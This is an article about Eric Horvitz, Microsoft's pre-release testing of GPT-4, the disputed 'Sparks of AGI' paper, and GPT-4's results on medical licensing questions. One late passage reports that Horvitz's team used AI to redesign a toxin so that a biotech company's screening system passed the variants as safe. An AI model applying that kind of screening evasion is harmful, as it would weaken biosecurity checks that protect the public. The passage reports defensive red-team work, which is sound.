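# Eric Horvitz and the early assessment of GPT-4: the "Sparks" paper and the medical studies

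## How Horvitz came to test GPT-4 before its release

Eric Horvitz is an American physician and computer scientist and Microsoft's first Chief Scientific Officer. In the second half of 2022, he became one of the first people outside OpenAI, the company that built GPT-4, to use the model, months before its public release in March 2023. In 2023 he co-authored three papers about it. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is the famous one, because it presented GPT-4 as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task. AGI has no agreed definition or test, and the paper started a long dispute. The other two papers examined how well GPT-4 answered medical examination questions and how much higher it could score with better instructions.

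### A doctor who studied decisions

As an undergraduate in biophysics, Horvitz recorded the firing of single neurons in rats, and he entered Stanford's medical school intending to study human intelligence through neuroscience. In *Human Flourishing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Doctor's Art, he recalled that he increasingly doubted anyone would get the tools to understand a system as large as the brain from its foundations. He began cycling from anatomy class to graduate courses in artificial intelligence, and finished with both an MD and a PhD.

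Horvitz's dissertation dealt with bounded rationality, or how a person or a machine should act with too little time or information to work out the best answer. In a talk at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025), he gave the example of a program that is still computing while the patient gasps for breath. More computing might improve the advice, but the delay harms the patient. To decide well whether to keep computing, the program has to estimate how likely its present answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong or late answer would do.

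Horvitz joined Microsoft in 1993 and rose to direct its research laboratories. In March 2020 he became the company's first Chief Scientific Officer, according to Engadget's *Microsoft appoints its first-ever chief scientific officer* (2020). In a statement quoted by GeekWire, he described the role as "cross-company leadership" on scientific matters and on issues where science, technology and society meet. Peter Lee took over Microsoft Research in the same reshuffle, so Horvitz no longer ran the laboratories when GPT-4 arrived.

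Horvitz chaired Aether (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), the Microsoft committee through which he came to test GPT-4. He told Pioneers of AI, in *Flourishing in the age of AI*, that he and Brad Smith, Microsoft's chief counsel, formed it in 2016 because AI systems were about to enter decisions that only people had made before. The committee began by writing six principles, including fairness, transparency, and reliability and safety. Microsoft's reviewers came to treat an AI application as sensitive if it could injure someone physically or psychologically, affected a person's chances in life (such as access to a loan or medical care), or threatened human rights. Horvitz says they have reviewed hundreds of cases and have sometimes stopped a project. He also co-founded Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which, according to the National Academy of Medicine, oversees policy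 and compliance across the company's products.

### What GPT-4 was

GPT-4 is a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and carry out written tasks. Horvitz compares the training to hide and seek. Engineers hide a word, the model guesses it, and the original text supplies the right answer. Earlier methods needed experts to label each X-ray or pathology slide by hand, and such data were scarce. Training on text doesn't need these labels, so it can use enormous collections. Most of these models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Horvitz conjectures that the pressure to predict well forces these systems to build rich internal models of the world.

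OpenAI made GPT-4 in two stages. It first trained the model to predict the next token, which produced the base model. It then fine-tuned the base model, training it further with people's judgements of its answers so that it would follow instructions and avoid harmful output. This produced the release model, which the public received. The two versions do equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

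Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 80 percent to each of a hundred answers, about eighty are correct. GPT-4's base model came close to this standard on a subset of a broad multiple-choice test, but the second stage of training made its calibration markedly worse.

GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, was the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or hardware, so outsiders had to compare the two models by their results. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 percent. On a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent. OpenAI also showed human raters a pair of answers to each of 5,214 user requests, one from each model, without telling them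 which model had written which. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 percent of the requests.

Other results hardly changed. The two models got the same middling mark for writing on the Graduate Record Examination and the same poor mark in Advanced Placement English literature, and both scored below the fifth percentile in competitive programming. GPT-4 also still made up facts, a failing known as hallucination.

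### The first tests inside Microsoft

Horvitz (2023) writes in *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* that he first encountered GPT-4 in the fall of 2022, when Aether's leadership and engineering teams had early access to look for possible harms and wider effects on society. Hanna Wallach, who studies fairness in AI at Microsoft, said on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* that she heard about the model earlier, in the summer, and that Aether began a rapid evaluation while she was out of the office for a couple of weeks. The committee may have started before Horvitz, its chair, first encountered the model. Horvitz describes a comprehensive analysis, with attention to safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness, while Wallach says the first evaluation was only meant as a starting point for longer work.

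Wallach returned to mixed findings. The testers thought the model was far more fluent than GPT-3 and better at reasoning, and some found it promising for spotting harmful content. But it still had the risks they knew from GPT-3, perhaps in stronger form, as well as new ones. It produced stereotypes and unfounded statements. It could write very persuasively, and it could combine scientific and technical knowledge so quickly that the testers worried about who might use it. A couple of months later, Wallach learned that Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. The testers were therefore looking for harms in a model that their own employer was building into a product. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023.

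While the wider team worked on safety and fairness, Horvitz explored hard problems in medicine, education and the sciences. He wrote that GPT-4 left him "awestruck", and he called it a "polymath" for joining ideas and methods from fields that are usually separate. He felt that the improvement over GPT-3.5 was like a "phase transition", the physics term for an abrupt change of state, such as water freezing.

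He published these recollections on a Microsoft site in May 2023 and included no test results, but colleagues reacted in similar terms. Ece Kamar, deputy director of Microsoft's Redmond laboratory, also spoke of a phase transition in her episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* and said she had not expected to see such abilities for many years.

OpenAI's measurements support the phrase only in part. Before training had got far, the company forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models. It fitted the curve

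L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, a and b are constants fitted to the data, and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and GPT-4 still landed very near the curve. On that measure nothing abrupt happened. OpenAI also predicted much of the model's performance on a set of programming problems. It did find some abilities hard to foresee, including one reasoning task on which larger models had tended to do worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A person who moved straight from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as Horvitz did, skipped everything in between and met the whole difference at once, so his phrase is a fair report of the experience and a weaker description of how the model came about.

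With OpenAI's support, Horvitz then invited twenty experts to try GPT-4 in confidence before its release and to write about it, unpaid, for a collection called the AI Anthology. Microsoft (2023) lists among the contributors the mathematician Terence Tao, the historian Ada Palmer and Kristen DiCerbo, chief learning officer of the teaching organisation Khan Academy. Each received case studies in education, science and medicine from Horvitz's own sessions with the model, along with two questions: how this technology and its successors might contribute to human flourishing, and how society might best guide it to that end.

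The essays began to appear at the end of May 2023. They brought in people from well outside the industry, at a time when very few such people had seen the model. They are less useful as a check on Horvitz's impressions, because the contributors started from examples he had picked and a question about benefits.

### Three papers and their authors

"Sparks" appeared in March 2023 and ran to 155 pages. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?* counts fourteen authors. They listed themselves alphabetically, so Horvitz's position doesn't show how much of the work he did. The press treated Sébastien Bubeck as the leader. The New York Times called him the lead author and traced the title to him and Peter Lee, in a story that Khaleej Times republished as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. Bubeck headed a machine learning group at Microsoft Research, which Horvitz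 had handed over to Lee three years earlier. The team worked with an early version of GPT-4, before it had been fine-tuned against hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output.

Bubeck had little faith in standard tests. He said on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) that they were too easy for GPT-4 and might have been in its training data. Such overlap, called contamination, can inflate a model's score. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left BIG-bench out of the reported results. Bubeck preferred to ask the model creative questions that nobody was likely to have answered online.

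The medical papers relied on standard tests instead. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), published shortly after the model's release, tested GPT-4 on several public sets of medical questions and on official practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step examination that doctors must pass to practise in the United States. The five researchers wanted to know what GPT-4 could do without special help, so they kept the prompt as plain as possible, a prompt being the text given to a model. Some prompts were zero-shot, with no worked examples before the question, and others were 5-shot, with five examples picked at random.

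In November 2023 a larger group studied how far better prompts could raise the scores, a question this had left open. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called Medprompt in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* Medprompt uses chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

Harsha Nori of Microsoft is the first author of both medical papers. Horvitz is listed last on both, among five names on one and eighteen on the other. In medicine and much of computer science, the last place usually goes to the senior researcher who guided the work. Horvitz is also one of the Medprompt paper's two corresponding authors, who handle readers' questions, and he presented its results for Microsoft. This doesn't prove that he designed the experiments, but it ties him to them far more closely than an alphabetical place among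 fourteen names, as on the Sparks paper, would.

Their subject also makes the medical papers better evidence than "Sparks" of how Horvitz himself judges a model. Medicine was one of the fields he had chosen in the fall of 2022. The first medical paper tests calibration as well as accuracy, because doctors need to know how far to trust an answer. His dissertation had raised much the same problem about the program with the gasping patient.

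It is still reasonable to treat "Sparks" as partly Horvitz's work. He speaks of it as something "we wrote", says a reader can almost see the electricity and the surprise in it, and lists it on his website next to the two medical studies. The paper is good evidence of what he was willing to endorse, but weaker evidence of his methods.

The medical papers have a different weakness, which is that neither is an evaluation by outsiders. Both include an author from OpenAI, Scott Mayer McKinney, whom OpenAI's report credits with helping to evaluate GPT-4's capabilities and check for contamination. He gave the Microsoft researchers a colleague with inside knowledge of the model.

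## What the "Sparks" paper claimed and why the word AGI was disputed

"Sparks" mainly claimed that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, quoted those words in a hostile blog post the day after the paper appeared. This account of the paper is based on press reports, interviews with its authors, and critics such as Marcus.

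The "Sparks" paper's definition of AGI, reproduced in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here*, covers systems with broad abilities, "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", at or above the human level. GPT-4 did not meet this definition, as Bubeck acknowledged. He told Microsoft Research in March 2023 that the model could not plan ahead, began every session with no memory of the last one, and could not easily learn a new concept. His interviewer distinguished "lowercase" AGI, meaning more general kinds of intelligence, from the capital-letter AGI that the field had long pursued. Bubeck agreed that GPT-4 was the lowercase kind, and thought that memory and learning would make it the capital-letter kind. The authors and their critics therefore agreed on much of what GPT-4 lacked, but disagreed about whether a system with those gaps should be called AGI.

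Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times, in a story republished by Khaleej Times, that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour. They chose the phrase "Sparks of AGI" because they hoped it would make other scientists curious.

### How the researchers tested GPT-4

The team distrusted standard tests, so they made up tasks that were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data and judged the answers themselves. They had signed confidentiality agreements and could discuss the model only with others who had access. A small group met every Friday in a conference room to share their findings, according to This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, broadcast in June 2023.

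One puzzle asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT suggested standing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested putting the book at the bottom, then the eggs in three rows of three, then the laptop, and finally the bottle and the nail. This is good evidence that GPT-4 handled the question better than ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that it understood the physics. Bubeck called the plan "absolutely the right answer", but the puzzle has no answer key, and the plan as he read it out included nothing to stop the eggs from rolling. Someone would have to vary the objects many times and build the stacks to find out how well GPT-4 grasped weight and shape.

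Bubeck had the idea for the unicorn in the middle of the night. GPT-4 could only write text, so he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams in mathematical documents. The code produced a crude animal with an oval body, rectangular legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorised code for a unicorn. So the researchers deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and gave the result to a new session of GPT-4, which had no record of the first drawing. They told it the unicorn needed a horn, and it put one on the head.

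This is the strongest of the three examples, because the researchers changed the problem to test whether GPT-4 had simply memorised a drawing. It could not have used a memorised drawing to find the head after they turned the animal round. The result suggests that GPT-4 could connect the parts of an animal with positions in a piece of code. Bubeck went further and said that it "really understands what is a unicorn". One animal in one drawing language can't show how far the skill extends, or whether the model had anything like a mental picture.

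The third task was a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof goes back to Euclid. Suppose that someone has a complete list of the primes, p₁ to pₙ, and consider the number

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1

Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. Every whole number above 1 has at least one prime factor, so N must have one that is missing from the list. Unlike the stack of eggs, a proof is either valid or not, and a reader can check it line by line. But this argument appears in countless textbooks, and GPT-4 could have learned it there. The task shows that the model could put known mathematics into an unusual form without breaking the logic, which is a real skill, but it is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could find a proof that nobody had written down.

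### The objections

Marcus thought the claim was too vague to be proved wrong. He asked whether a calculator, Siri or the 1960s chatbot Eliza might also be an early, incomplete AGI. The calculator is a weak comparison because it does one kind of task, while GPT-4 could handle tasks in law, medicine, code and verse, and the paper's definition includes breadth. The word "early" is harder to defend. If a system can lack planning, memory and learning and still be an early version of something that has them, it is hard to think of a result that would have refuted the claim.

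Outsiders also couldn't check the work properly. OpenAI kept the training data secret, so nobody outside could confirm that a task was new to the model, and Marcus complained that readers had to take everything "on faith". He also relayed a concern from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so a question that was new to the model might not remain so. Anyone could soon put the same questions to the public GPT-4, but Microsoft maintained that this model was less powerful than the early version its researchers had used. An outsider who failed to repeat a result could not tell whether the paper was wrong or the model had changed.

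Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the paper describes its own approach as subjective and informal and concedes that it may not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, told Wired that the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "really over-the-top claims" (repeated in University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). Ringer also feared that praise for a system's intelligence would lead people to trust it when it was deeply flawed.

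Informal exploration is a reasonable way to start on an unfamiliar system, and "Sparks" also reported failures. GPT-4 was terrible at tic-tac-toe, made basic arithmetic errors, and confidently placed a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport. But exploration is a weak basis for a verdict. Colleagues who meet each week to share surprises will naturally dwell on the striking answers, and without a fixed set of questions and a count of the failures, a reader can't tell how typical those answers were.

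The authors themselves disagreed. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician who had begun as a sceptic, spent days discussing mathematics with GPT-4 and decided that it was an "intellectual being" by his standards, though he then wondered whether to call it intelligent. Lee still would not say that it truly understood.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, objected to the comparison with people. She said that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines, and that it is wrong to think of AI and humans as rivals in "some sort of game show competition". Bubeck accepted part of this. GPT-4 had beaten every human user on one website's mock Amazon interview for software engineers, but he warned that a headline about hiring it would be misleading. An interview written for people doesn't check whether the candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people almost always do. "Sparks" still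 depends on the comparison Gopnik rejected, because it defines AGI as having abilities "at or above human-level".

Microsoft had $13 billion in OpenAI and its own products built on GPT-4, so it gained if people thought the model was a historic advance. That is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't discredit results such as the unicorn drawing. But Microsoft could also have lost access to the technology if GPT-4 had been found to be AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's models was supposed to expire once OpenAI achieved AGI. Elon Musk used this in his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. His complaint, which Reason published, quotes the claim from "Sparks" to support the argument that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

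### What Horvitz himself believed

Horvitz was more cautious about AGI than the paper's title suggested. In a Fortune interview in late April, Mathews (2023) asked him whether language models were laying the groundwork for AGI. He replied that AI had, to him, "always been about general intelligence". He said researchers had looked since the 1950s for principles that might apply to both humans and machines, which he called "an aerodynamics of intelligence". He said the term AGI caught on among people outside the field when they saw that AI's successes were narrow. On this view, "Sparks" returned to an old research question, and the label mattered less to Horvitz than to his critics.

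Asked again, he said he was "uncertain" whether language models could be the foundation. The sparks he had seen were unexpected abilities, such as the ability to draw in a system that he said had not been trained on visual information. He said a scientist who sees a spark will follow it, but a few sparks from a flint don't guarantee anything more sustained.

GPT-4 was poor at backtracking, or returning to an earlier step to change it when an attempt fails. Bubeck gave the example of asking which single digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 to change to reach a different total. A person tries one digit, works out the effect, and tries another if it fails. GPT-4 picked a digit almost at random and then made further mistakes in justifying it, because its wrong answer had become part of the text from which it predicted the next word. Horvitz found it odd that a system could prove in verse that there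 are infinitely many primes yet fail at multiplication. He said it was not really human-like because it was by turns "fabulously brilliant and embarrassingly stupid".

The month before the interview, more than 20,000 people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Horvitz said he respected the signatories but found the request ill-defined and perhaps unworkable. He instead wanted faster research and more investment in "understanding and guiding and even regulating" the technology. He preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses. He also shared some of the critics' discomfort with secrecy. He wanted academic researchers to have access to these models, but opposed open release of the raw versions because making them safer had taken so much work.

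Horvitz worried most about people using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation, and least about "science-fiction-centric notions" of machines outsmarting humanity and taking over. A month later, on 30 May 2023 according to IT Brew (2023), the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement lists Horvitz among its signatories, with his Microsoft title.

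Someone who had read only the interview would not have expected him to sign the statement, but the two positions don't contradict each other. The statement doesn't mention a takeover, so someone who fears what people will do with AI could sign it for that reason. A remote danger can also deserve priority if it is grave enough.

In later talks he was still both excited and doubtful. At MIT in October 2025, The Tech reported, he said that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, could not come close to how humans learn in real time from particular remembered events. He expected further scaling and better designs to help, and predicted that in fifty years today's transformers would look like a Franklin stove, an eighteenth-century improvement on the open fireplace. He again described the danger of misuse, explaining that his team had used AI to redesign a toxin so that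 a biotech company's screening system passed the variants as safe.

At Stanford in February 2026, Horvitz spoke of changes to the "trajectory of human existence" that would take decades to understand. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) also reports that he compared AI companies with electric power companies, which can't guarantee the safety of everything people plug in.

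### Attempts to score AGI

Three years after "Sparks", the field still had no agreed way to settle the argument. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) wrote that the lack of a clear framework "fuels subjective claims" and proposed one based on human cognitive abilities. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the tests for the framework.

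*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, defined AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scored models on ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each weighted at 10 percent, with tests adapted from ones that psychologists give people. A score of 100 percent would mean AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

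| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

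The zero for storing memories matches what Bubeck said in 2023. The zero for reasoning about new problems is far more damaging, because "Sparks" made its strongest claims about reasoning. That score partly covers theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Lee had tried a puzzle in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. GPT-4 correctly said that John would expect to find the cat in the basket, and added that the box and the basket thought nothing. Bubeck said he could not tell its theory of mind from an adult's. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for it. Their sample question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. The cat puzzle was a poor choice for a team that wanted new tasks, because it is well known and GPT-4 may have been trained on versions of it. The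 early model may also have been better than the one Hendrycks and colleagues scored.

The 27 percent total is less exact than it looks because it depends on the choice of equal weights. Without sight and hearing, where a text-only model can't score, GPT-4 would get 27 out of 80, or 34 percent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead lowers the figures by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in culture. The ordinary average is 80 out of 100, and the paper gives the geometric mean as 6.3. A true geometric mean would be zero because one of the scores is zero, so the published figure implies that the zero was replaced with about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would have produced about 40. The method does show that GPT-4's abilities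 were very uneven, but its exact numbers deserve little weight.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, started from the meaning that psychologists give to general intelligence. For them it describes the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He compared 19 models on five standard tests and calculated a general score for each:

G = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + z₄v₄ + z₅v₅

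Each z measures how far a model scored above or below the average on one test, and each v is that test's weight. One common factor explained 90 percent of the variation between models. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model to 100 for the strongest, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 and GPT-4 scored 58.

This supports the impression in "Sparks" of a large, broad improvement. It doesn't mean GPT-4 is 58 percent of the way to AGI, since the top of the scale is only the best model in the sample. Krakauer also notes that the pattern may partly reflect shared training data, or later models being better at everything.

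Gopnik's objection also applies to such scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a standard human test can be perfectly repeatable and still not measure in a machine what it measures in people.

### Later mathematics and the evidence of 2023

Bubeck had proposed a clearer test in March 2023. He said there would be "just no ambiguity" if a model proved theorems that people could not. GPT-4 could not do this, but he thought it plausible that a successor would.

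In December 2024 Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, debated Tom McCoy of Yale at the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024). The motion was that current methods of scaling language models were enough to produce the proof techniques that major open conjectures need. On a 2026 episode of OpenAI's podcast, *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, Bubeck recalled what appears to be the same event, saying that about 80 percent of the audience voted no at the start and about half at the end. Ernest Ryu, another guest on the episode, described how he had since settled a 42-year-old question in optimisation in about twelve hours of work with ChatGPT, correcting its mistakes along the way.

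Bubeck also said on OpenAI's podcast that, in an early trial, one of the company's models had answered ten questions left by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. A website listed the questions as open, but the answers were already in published papers. A few months later, he said, the models had produced more than ten solutions that were entirely new and good enough for leading journals. Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2026) also reported that AI systems had solved a few problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

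The "Sparks" paper was right about the direction of progress, at least in mathematics, where systems developed from language models have since passed the test that Bubeck called unambiguous. Marcus had written in 2023 that GPT-4 had little to do with AGI, and in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to* he still doubted that language models were the way to reach it. Passing the test doesn't settle whether these systems are AGI. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) predicted that experts would struggle to agree even on what counts as a discovery by an AI, and a mathematical proof doesn't show that a system can remember last week or learn a job.

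None of this makes the 2023 evidence sufficient. One experienced researcher told This American Life that next-word prediction would improve a little more and then level off. The eggs, the unicorn and the rhyming proof were compatible with both his forecast and Bubeck's. They justified closer study, which is roughly what Horvitz told Fortune. Progress after GPT-4 also took more than scaling. Bubeck said on the podcast that asking whether scaling alone would be enough had been the "wrong framing", because OpenAI's gains in mathematics had also depended on a great deal of new research.

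## How GPT-4 did on medical examinations

Unlike "Sparks", the first medical paper had a fixed set of questions, an answer key and a count of the mistakes. Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two sets of official practice material for the USMLE. The larger set, the Self Assessment, has 2,173 questions, and they bought it from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the exam. The Sample Exam has 376 questions, and anyone can download it.

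The researchers also used four public collections of questions on which others had already compared models. MedQA's questions come from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and MedMCQA's come from entrance exams for Indian medical schools. MMLU is the 57-subject test that OpenAI had also used, and the researchers kept only its medical subjects. In PubMedQA, the model reads text from the abstract of a research paper and answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe.

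### One letter per answer

Each prompt introduced multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, gave the question and its lettered options, and ended where the answer should begin. GPT-4 then had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

The researchers also made sure that the reply would be a valid letter. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. OpenAI's software lets the user add a bonus to chosen tokens. With a score z and a bonus b, the probability of the letter A is

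P(A) = e^(z_A + b_A) ÷ Σ e^(z + b)

where the sum runs over every token the model knows. The researchers set b to 25 for the letters on offer and left it at 0 for everything else. This multiplies the weight of each letter by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so no other token has a realistic chance. Because every letter gets the same bonus, the model's preferences among them stay as they were.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 on the same questions. Outsiders could not use Flan-PaLM, Google's large language model, so the researchers took its scores from Google's published results, which covered only the public collections. The table shows the main results from Nori and colleagues as percentages of correct answers.

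| Question set | GPT-4, 5-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, 5-shot | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Flan-PaLM, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE Self Assessment | 86.65 | 83.76 | 53.61 | 49.10 | – |
| USMLE Sample Exam | 86.70 | 84.31 | 58.78 | 56.91 | – |
| MedQA (US, four options) | 81.38 | 78.87 | 53.57 | 50.82 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | 72.36 | 69.52 | 51.02 | 50.08 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | 74.40 | 75.20 | 60.20 | 71.60 | 79.0 |

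The passing score on the USMLE is about 60 percent. GPT-3.5 failed both official sets, and GPT-4 passed both by more than 20 points. The paper's introduction lists GPT-4's zero-shot scores as 86.65 and 86.7 percent, but the results tables show that these are its 5-shot scores. Its zero-shot scores are between two and three points lower. GPT-4 passes either way, but the error could mislead anyone comparing it with a model tested without examples.

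PubMedQA is the only dataset on which Flan-PaLM beat GPT-4. Its questions come with the relevant text, so it probably tests careful reading more than medical knowledge. GPT-4 also scored slightly lower on it with five worked examples than with none.

### Questions without their pictures

Nori and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could only read text, yet many USMLE questions come with a photograph, chart or scan. Going through the Self Assessment by hand, they found 314 such questions. They kept these in the test and gave GPT-4 only the words. With five examples in the prompt, it got 69.75 percent of them right, against 89.51 percent of the other 1,859. Together these give the overall score:

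(314 × 69.75% + 1,859 × 89.51%) ÷ 2,173 = 86.65%

GPT-4 correctly answered 219 questions with pictures and 1,664 without. An earlier study of ChatGPT had dropped the questions with pictures. If Nori and colleagues had done the same, GPT-4's overall score would have been almost three percentage points higher.

GPT-4 did surprisingly well on questions that referred to pictures it never saw. In one example from the paper, a 45-year-old man has had heartburn for ten years, mostly after late or spicy meals. GPT-4 had to choose the most likely cause without seeing the photograph of his lower oesophagus that the question referred to. It correctly chose excessive relaxation of the muscle that keeps acid in the stomach. When the researchers asked how it had managed without the photograph, it replied that the man's history already pointed to acid reflux.

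That is sound medicine, and a good student might answer the same way. But GPT-4 wrote the explanation after giving its answer, so it doesn't show how the model reached that answer. The researchers credited a mixture of logical reasoning and "test-taking strategies". They did not separate the questions that need the picture from those that only include one among the 314, so we can't tell from the 69.75 percent how much of GPT-4's success came from guessing well.

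### Confidence and the cost of safety training

To measure calibration, Nori and colleagues grouped the model's answers by the probability it had assigned them and counted how many in each group were right. GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time in the group where its probability averaged 0.96. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time.

This difference could change a treatment decision. Suppose that a treatment does an amount of good B if the diagnosis is right and an amount of harm H if it is wrong. With a probability p that the diagnosis is right, treatment is worthwhile when

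p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (B + H)

If the harm would be nine times as great as the benefit, p has to exceed 0.9 to justify treatment. A doctor who trusted a stated probability of 0.96 would treat the patient. That would be reasonable with GPT-4, because the real probability is about 0.93, but a serious mistake with GPT-3.5.

The method only works when the model chooses from a short list. A doctor who asks an open question gets several paragraphs with no probability attached, and the paper describes calibrating such answers as an open research problem. Nori and colleagues compared the release model only with GPT-3.5, not with the base model, so their result doesn't show how much the second stage of training reduced calibration on medical questions.

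OpenAI had found the base and release versions of GPT-4 about equal on exams, but Nori and colleagues report that the base model did 3 to 5 percent better on the medical sets. They suggest that training the release model to be safe and follow instructions may have made it somewhat less accurate.

The gap between the base model and the release model depends heavily on the prompt. Across the three steps of the Self Assessment, weighted by number of questions, the base model scored about 3.5 points higher with no examples but only 1.7 points higher with five. The researchers also adapted the release model's prompt to look like a conversation, so the two versions received slightly different text. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each version handled the format, which five examples would help with. On PubMedQA, the base model scored 80.4 percent with no examples, higher than Flan-PaLM.

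### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

Nori and colleagues could not search GPT-4's training data, so they looked for signs of contamination in the model's output. Their method, the memorization effects Levenshtein detector (MELD), splits a test item in half, gives the model the first half, and has it generate a continuation as long as the second. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely next token.

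MELD then compares the continuation with the real second half. The Levenshtein distance between two pieces of text is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity is

1 − (distance ÷ greatest possible distance)

and a similarity of at least 0.95 counts as a near-exact match. If both pieces have 200 characters, up to ten edits are allowed. Nobody could reproduce a long exam question that closely by chance, so a match is strong evidence that the model has memorised it.

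The researchers first tried MELD on SQuAD 2.0, a popular public set of reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4 reproduced 17 percent of these with 99 percent overlap. On the two USMLE sets, the overlap never reached 50 percent.

The paper's appendix gives two conflicting descriptions of the final calculation. The text describes it as the share of items with a near-exact match, while the formal algorithm averages the similarity of the items that pass the threshold. That average could never be as low as 17 percent, so the published result must be the share.

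The absence of a match is much weaker evidence about memorisation than a match is. GPT-4 reproduced fewer than a fifth of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 at 99 percent overlap, even though that dataset was almost certainly in its training data. A model can also learn the answer to a question without learning its wording, for instance from students discussing it online. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that MELD misses an unknown share of memorised items, and that the USMLE questions may have been in GPT-4's training data.

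They also argue that contamination is unlikely because the official material is behind a paywall. That is a fair point about the Self Assessment, but the Sample Exam is free, and their own appendix lists its public web addresses. GPT-4's nearly identical scores on the two sets are mildly reassuring, since contamination of the Sample Exam alone should have raised GPT-4's score on it.

### From the exam to the clinic

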